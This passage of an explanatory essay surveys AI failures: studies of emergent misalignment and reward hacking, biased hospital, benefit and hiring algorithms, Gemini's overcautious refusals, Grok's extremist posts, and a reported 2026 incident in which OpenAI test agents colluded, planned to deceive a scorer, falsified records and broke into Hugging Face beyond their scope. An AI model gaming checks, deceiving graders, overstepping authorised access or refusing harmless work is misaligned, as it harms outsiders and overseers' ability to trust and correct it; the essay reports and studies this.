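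Newer models still favor some groups over others in forced choices. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, used a similar method and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. This result is open to the same objections about wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it measures which countries a model trusts or would like to see gain influence. Someone could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives equally, so the dashboard doesn't show whether the exchange rates have changed.

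The evidence supports the modest claim that many models favour some groups when they have to choose, but not that GPT-4o would apply a fixed weight of "ten to one" to every decision. If a superintelligence's weights also changed with the task, it might neglect the South when planning hospitals but not when buying drugs. People would then find the bias hard to detect, but the AI would also be less likely to build a society that was unfair in the same way everywhere.

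### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow fault can make it hostile to people. They gave GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests answered with code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and tested it in other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set of answers. They then asked the models 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed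 an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned, so neither the subject nor the fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors in a dataset.

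The researchers also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers and received a higher score when they were wrong. It became misaligned in several fields, even though it saw no examples of bad answers. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

The strength of the effect varies a lot. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a replication from August 2026, reports misaligned answers at rates between 16.67% and 35%, depending on the model and the field.

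In *Activation Oracles* (2025), by contrast, only one of six fine-tuned models became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. Misalignment was apparently rarer because the training data also included ordinary conversations. Even at the highest of these rates, about two thirds of a model's answers were not misaligned.

### A villain already in the model

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning to find out why a narrow fault spreads. They used a tool that breaks this activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns, called features, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave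 better.

Some researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, including villains. When developers then train it to give bad car advice, strengthening its tendency to imitate a villain is an efficient way to make that advice more likely. The model may then also do other things the villain would do, such as recommend bank robbery.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona in a model before any bad training, then tests its effect by intervening on it and comparing the results with those of random interventions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. How a fault spreads therefore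 seems to depend partly on what the model learned earlier.

A villain has to know what people value in order to work against it, so these models are more like Tomasik's AI, whose goals are reversed by a stray minus sign, than like a paperclip maximiser. They are also hostile to people, whereas most writers on extinction predict indifference.

### How easily the damage comes undone

At first, these models seemed easy to repair. When Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. (The paper's summary table gives 200 examples.) Fine-tuning on the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

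The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels when retraining ended. Retraining on health advice mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other behaviour, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

More seriously, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing good data with bad, or training on good data afterwards, can produce a model that passes the usual tests but becomes misaligned again when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. If the health ministry's AI had learned its bad habits from Southern hospital records, for example, a surface correction might leave it behaving well in every general test but badly whenever it read a file in those hospitals' format.

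*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how to interpret both misalignment and realignment in trained models. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to restore a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended on a superficial property of the training data. When the researchers evened out that property without changing the data's meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. This suggests that researchers shouldn't conclude much from how quickly a single model recovers.

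Looking inside a model might catch problems that tests miss. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona was already more active, although the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, Wang and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they compared a model before and after a short training run. Finding an unknown fault after months of training would be much harder.

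### Learning to cheat

Companies have no reason to deliberately train a product on insecure code, but they do reward models for passing tests, which a model can learn to pass by cheating. This is called reward hacking, and it is the problem with proxies in practice. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems also became more deceptive, made up more information and sabotaged oversight more often. They didn't become broadly malicious, and one such model scored 0% on the main misalignment test even though its toxic persona had become more active.

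In November 2025, Anthropic also reported that models that learned reward hacking in training went on to misbehave in other ways. These results are more relevant to ordinary AI development than the experiments with insecure code, because the problem can arise without anyone choosing bad training examples. For example, if a ministry rewarded its AI for closing files, the AI might learn to close them improperly and also lie to the auditors.

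One proposed remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will learn to misbehave only when asked. *Conditional misalignment* finds that this too can leave misalignment that reappears in response to certain cues. Training a model on its own answers or on written reasoning generally reduces the problem, but neither eliminates it.

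### Mistakes with no pattern

All these experiments look for a consistent fault, but an AI might also fail in a different way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They divided error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another. In the simplest version, error = bias² + variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

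Suppose the health ministry's AI sets the South's budget many times from the same information, and each decision differs from the correct amount as follows.

| Error in the South's budget | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £3 million too low | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| £3 million too low or too high, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| £1 million or £5 million too low, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

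The first AI discriminates against the South, while the second is merely unreliable, though their total errors are the same.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent, or random, their errors were. To check whether this was only because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were still more incoherent, and about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

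Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical optimum. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

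Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An AI might shut down a Northern hospital's power one year and contaminate a Southern water supply the next, for reasons unrelated to either region. Such failures could kill many people, but not in the way either side predicts.

However, incoherence measures what share of a model's error is random, not how large the error is. If a better model reduced bias² from 50 to 1 and variance from 50 to 9, its total error would fall from 100 to 10, making it much safer, even though its incoherence would rise from 50% to 90%.

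Developers can also reduce randomness without correcting a wrong objective. Averaging the answers of ten copies of a model leaves about a tenth of the variance but all of the bias. Averaging is harder with actions in the world, which people often can't reverse and try again. But a superintelligence that could correct its random errors well would pursue a wrong objective more reliably. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they used tasks with clear right answers, and they worry that where the training target itself is wrong, that error would come to dominate as models improve.

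Their results concern whether a model's mistakes repeat. They are compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, meaning that the models' choices come closer to fitting a single ranking. A person can likewise have settled views about what matters and still make erratic mistakes on a long, difficult job.

### Favouritism, hostility and indifference

Forced-choice experiments provide some evidence for the first predicted failure, an AI that favours some people over others. None of these experiments found the second, an AI that gives people no weight. Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across the contexts that Trhlik and colleagues tested. Earlier work had found that different models agree in ranking saved lives above money, so an AI that answered as if people didn't matter would have stood out.

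But an indifferent AI that understood people could give the same answers, as Yudkowsky's con artist would. A model's behavior over a long task, when nobody seems to be checking, would be better evidence.

The spread of narrow faults supports the view that failures are fundamental in the sense used here. GPT-4o learned to recommend bank robbery, which nobody had chosen to teach it, because of how fine-tuning acted on what it already contained. A developer who had checked only its car advice would have missed this. The quick repair of these faults counts against the more pessimistic version of that view, in which developers can't reliably put good values into a system. If a few hundred good examples can restore a decent character, the same unpredictable process can also work in the developers' favour. The hidden misalignment reported in *Conditional misalignment* weakens this evidence, but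 much of the bad behaviour still went away in ordinary use.

Both the spread of a narrow fault and its repair may depend on how today's models learn. A language model is trained on text about helpful people and villains, so a little more training can move it from one character towards the other. A system that learned almost entirely by trial and error, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, might have neither character. In that case, a narrow fault might not spread, but developers would have no decent character to restore.

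Wang and colleagues warn that as models overtake people, people may find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, so training could reward cheating that nobody notices. Their repair worked because the researchers knew the model was misaligned and had examples of secure code to retrain it with. Ministers who can't tell a good health plan from a bad one that looks good wouldn't know that their model was misaligned, and they wouldn't have reliable examples to retrain it with.

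## Failures recorded in deployed and tested systems

American hospitals have already relied on faulty software to rank patients by how much extra care they seemed to need. Its makers didn't notice the fault because the software did well on the measure they were checking. It had far less power than the imaginary health ministry's AI, but it made a similar mistake with real patients.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

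Many US health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest products, using a hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside researchers, they could also see what the makers had trained the algorithm to predict.

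Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

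The algorithm didn't use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Sicker patients usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' trouble getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with later bills would have found it fair.

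The objective here contained only costs, so patients' need for care was a missing value. But the harm looked like the result of giving a value the wrong weight, since the same illness counted for less if the patient was Black.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new versions that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
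|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The version that predicted illness selected a group with nearly twice as large a share of Black patients as the version that predicted total cost did, and it found more of the illness. It was somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs, which might matter to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money.

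The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than its White patients. Changing the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Without a change, the bias might have reinforced itself, as in the loop Bohdal and colleagues describe, because patients who get less care also have smaller bills, and the next version would learn from those bills.

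The repair changed the algorithm's objective directly. Reserving places for Black patients would have been a surface correction, because the algorithm would still have predicted cost. The researchers could change the objective because somebody had chosen it from a list of things the hospital recorded, and they could choose another. Nobody can choose a language model's objective this way, because it is whatever training happened to produce.

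Human oversight corrected very little of the bias. Doctors made the final decision for most patients, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with the same score, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health in each of these groups.

Researchers have since looked for ways to spot a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examines the choice between costs and illness and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased target. This approach would help only where a hospital already records both costs and illness.

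### Benefit claims and job applications

The Dutch tax authority used software to pick out risky claims for childcare benefit. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the software treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Over many years, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that families repay their entire benefit because of a small paperwork error. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software only chose whom to investigate, and harsh rules and unyielding officials caused much of the harm. But an investigation could lead to a family's ruin, and foreign parents were more likely to face one.

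The most closely watched American case on hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he began to suspect a machine was screening him out when a rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night. He sued Workday in February 2023, arguing that its software disadvantages some groups even if nobody intends it to.

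Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024 on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. On 22 June 2026 she largely refused another request to dismiss the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and federal disability law can go ahead, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that this was not a final ruling on the merits; the judge decided only that the allegations were detailed enough to proceed.

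Workday denies the plaintiffs' claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that employers keep full control of hiring and that the software "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The hospital algorithm also ignored race and was still biased, so this statement wouldn't settle the matter even if accurate. The plaintiffs object to what they call proxy indicators, such as gaps in employment history, which an illness can cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the hospital algorithm's bias because they knew what it predicted and how sick the patients were, but a rejected applicant doesn't know what Workday's software predicts or who got the job.

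Audits avoid this problem by sending systems applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity. When Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with language models that rank CVs, the models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the models not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

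The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this preference. Karvonen and Marks then suppressed the models' internal representations of race and gender, which brought the gap below 2.5% in every test. This worked better than the instruction, which had failed under realistic conditions. Their study doesn't establish why the newer models had this preference. Training against the older prejudice may have overcorrected, as has happened elsewhere.

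### Two corrections that misfired

Image generators have often shown mostly White people when users ask for a doctor or a chief executive. Google tried to avoid this in its chatbot Gemini, but in February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. In a blog post on 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

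Google's correction made Gemini show a range of people, which makes sense in pictures of somebody walking a dog, but it didn't reliably limit that range to requests where users would want it. Google didn't publish enough detail to tell whether the tuning changed the model or only the requests that reached it. Gemini began making pictures of people again that August, with a newer image model.

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in the other direction. Musk had complained that it was too politically correct. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to Grok's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. The new instructions told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of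 the post it was answering. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put aside its usual values and echo users' extremist posts.

xAI said that the update hadn't changed the language model itself. If that's right, the model could already write such posts, a few sentences were enough to prompt them, and deleting those sentences stopped the posts without removing the ability. This resembles the villain persona that OpenAI's researchers found inside GPT-4o. However, the explanation is xAI's own account of its failure, and outsiders can't fully check it.

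Both companies reacted within days, which fits Hinton's view that bias is relatively easy to fix. But Gemini's pictures and Grok's posts were public. Patients never saw the hospital algorithm's scores for other people, and the study that exposed its bias appeared four years after the latest scores it examined.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failures recorded in 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent in the test must break into a program through one specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and meant them to work separately and without internet access.

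About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is the researcher who estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

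Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out what the flags must be without completing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked.

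Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but many agents wanted both, and in either case they were trying to pass a test.

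The agents gained nothing by breaking into another company's systems, because the strict scorer didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

### What the agents did about outsiders

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents often recognised that they had no permission. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

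Agents' objections occasionally changed their behavior. One agent refused to join. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen access. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which it did.

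The agents showed one another far more consideration than they showed Hugging Face. They shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that others could learn from them. Several described this in their reasoning as altruism. They acted as though other agents' success mattered a lot and Hugging Face's interests very little, so they weren't completely indifferent to others. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over from training in which it had rewarded agents for working together. If so, an AI could learn to favour a group that no one had thought of as a group.

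The attack also provides evidence for a step in the argument for extinction. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in getting access or equipment that might prove useful later. Bostrom predicted this behaviour from agents with almost any goal. But these agents were taking a hacking test, and hacking consists mostly of gaining access. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found nothing there that would help. The agents went much too far in seeking access, but only as far as the test seemed to require, and they showed no sign of wanting permanent control.

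### A repair that lasted a few days

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, and one OpenAI team saw them late that month. But the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how important the messages were. They closed one route, removed the access that agents had gained and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by 8 July new agents had found another way to communicate.

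This is very close to what Yudkowsky means by a nearest unblocked strategy. The repair blocked one method but left the impossible tasks and the habits that agents had learned in training. OpenAI later found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing. Earlier experiments had shown that models rewarded for cheating can misbehave in other ways, and something similar seems to have happened here during ordinary development. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the result a failure of alignment as much as of security.

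OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and put more work into alignment training. Only the training might change what an agent tries to do, since isolation and monitoring just limit the actions of a badly behaved agent.

The independent investigation has weaknesses that affect its findings about the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't have time to check carefully how it classified the motives. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. The broad account is well supported because the agents' messages, actions and reasoning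 all agree, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Other agents that exceeded their limits

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had found its models had breached three organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest breach was in April. A program that one of the models had published also ran on 15 outside systems.

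A test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the problem didn't end with the models involved in July. The institute gave OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference may be due to skill, since the figures exclude failed attempts. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

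OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press, and in September it paused training of its latest models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows developers can sometimes catch such behaviour before release, but it also suggests that the training and safeguards OpenAI had added since July were not yet enough.

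### Unequal treatment and disregard for outsiders

The hospital algorithm and the agents at OpenAI both went wrong because they relied on a proxy, which was next year's medical bills for the algorithm and a passing score for the agents. The outcomes differed because the algorithm could only rank patients, while the agents could look for new ways to raise their scores. The algorithm harmed a particular group because bills understated that group's illness. The agents harmed Hugging Face while looking for something useful there, and any other company with the same files could have been the target.

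A new target removed most of the hospital's bias, but rewriting OpenAI's scorer would not have changed the agents' behavior, because they were responding to a scorer they had imagined. Training had given them a general drive to pass tests, and they formed their own idea of what this test required.

So far, the unfair systems have probably harmed people more than the agents have. The Dutch scandal ruined families. In the hospital study, Black patients had more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, and other research links a gap of that size to a 30% difference in death rates. The algorithm made extra care harder to get for the people who needed it more, though it didn't cause their diabetes and nobody has measured how many deaths it contributed to. No account of the agent incidents describes an injury or a death. However, none of those agents was in charge of a hospital,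 and they recognised that they lacked permission and usually went ahead anyway.

None of these systems was a superintelligence. The hospital algorithm couldn't have become one, and people eventually shut the agents out of Hugging Face's systems. A more capable agent might have realised that the strict scorer didn't exist and left Hugging Face alone, or it might have attacked without setting off an alarm.

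The number of recorded incidents doesn't show which kind of failure is more common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed, or how many tasks agents finished without trouble. Discrimination is also hard to count, because a hospital can find it only if it records patients' race and somebody compares how sick patients of different races are at the same score. Companies test agents on hacking more closely than on most other work, so much of the misbehaviour they have found is hacking.

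## What experts, the public and the research record say

Counts of incidents can't show which failure is more likely. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about the dangers of AI, and others have counted what researchers publish. The results show how worried researchers are, but most of the survey questions don't distinguish between unfair societies and extinction.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

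AI Impacts, the project Katja Grace runs, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered most of them $50 to take part. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to reply. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) replied.

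The researchers wrote three versions of a question about the worst outcomes and gave each version to a different random group.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

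Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the group asked about loss of control gave higher answers, as a similar group had in 2022, probably because mentioning it makes the outcome easier to imagine. In another question, participants divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%.

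All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher could answer 20% because they fear that everyone will die, or because they fear that people will survive without any say in their future. It's also unclear whether a permanent dictatorship would count, because the dictator is human and the question is about the disempowerment of the human species. So we can't use the answers to work out how researchers divide their worry between the two failures.

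The survey's other forecasts are another reason to be careful with its numbers. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

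### Inequality worries more researchers than wrong goals

The same survey asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality. The scenario of biased AI systems making injustice worse didn't reach the top five.

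AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 10% of invited researchers replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Between 69% and 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about inequality, and a similar share about authoritarian control. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with wrongly set goals.

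The question measures concern, and Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might concern people because it's likely or because it would be disastrous. The answers therefore don't necessarily support people who expect an unfair society. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is 90% likely to widen the gap between rich and poor and 5% likely to kill everyone. She might call the first an extreme concern and the second a moderate one, even if she thinks extinction would be thousands of times worse. Worse inequality is also much milder than an unfair social order that nobody could ever undo.

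In 2023, participants judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than 80% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. The five-step argument for extinction requires AI to seek power, which these researchers seemed to find less likely than AI surprising people. However, they answered years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an AI could be dangerous even if most researchers thought it had only a 40% chance of seeking power.

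Only 20% of participants gave better than even odds that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices. If the doubters are right, auditors will have trouble telling whether a correction has changed an AI's objective or only its output.

### Naming a single worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts has a focus on existential risk. (Grace herself, though, wrote one of the more detailed critiques of the argument for extinction.)

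They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in the summer of 2024, had a response rate of 7.6% and analysed 4,260 sets of answers. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The worries closest to this dispute were much rarer:

- bias, 4.5%
- alignment and control, 4.0%
- concentration of power, 3.9%
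- inequality, 3.8%
- existential risk, 3.4%

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But no worry on their list reached 11%, and by the same standard, bias would be a fringe concern too. Bias and inequality together come to 8.3%, and alignment and existential risk to 7.4%, which is close to a tie. (Some answers fell into more than one category, so these sums may count a few people twice.)

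Their 3.4% is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that about half of researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because someone can think an outcome has a 10% chance of happening and still worry mostly about something else.

Women named bias twice as often as men (8% versus 4%). Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who didn't (5% versus 1%). This fits Bristow and colleagues' suggestion that the two camps disagree mainly about whether anyone will ever build an AI that people can't control.

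### Who answers

Survey results also depend on who agrees to take part. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who go to a talk on AI risk are probably already more worried than average.

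Academic samples may have the opposite problem of leaving out the people closest to the most advanced systems. AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Many respondents may also not know the arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In AI Impacts' data, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

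In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, they put five above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, the centralisation of power, and dangerous capabilities. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so an event could qualify without killing anyone or lasting long.

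The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% named structural effects, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions. Fewer named misaligned AI than either of these. The sample was small, with only ten people separating the top two answers, and the question didn't cover any superintelligence that might arrive after those ten years.

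### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in AI Impacts' survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that people use these ideas as a "smokescreen" to draw attention away from urgent present problems. Grace replies that someone should run at least one survey on whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

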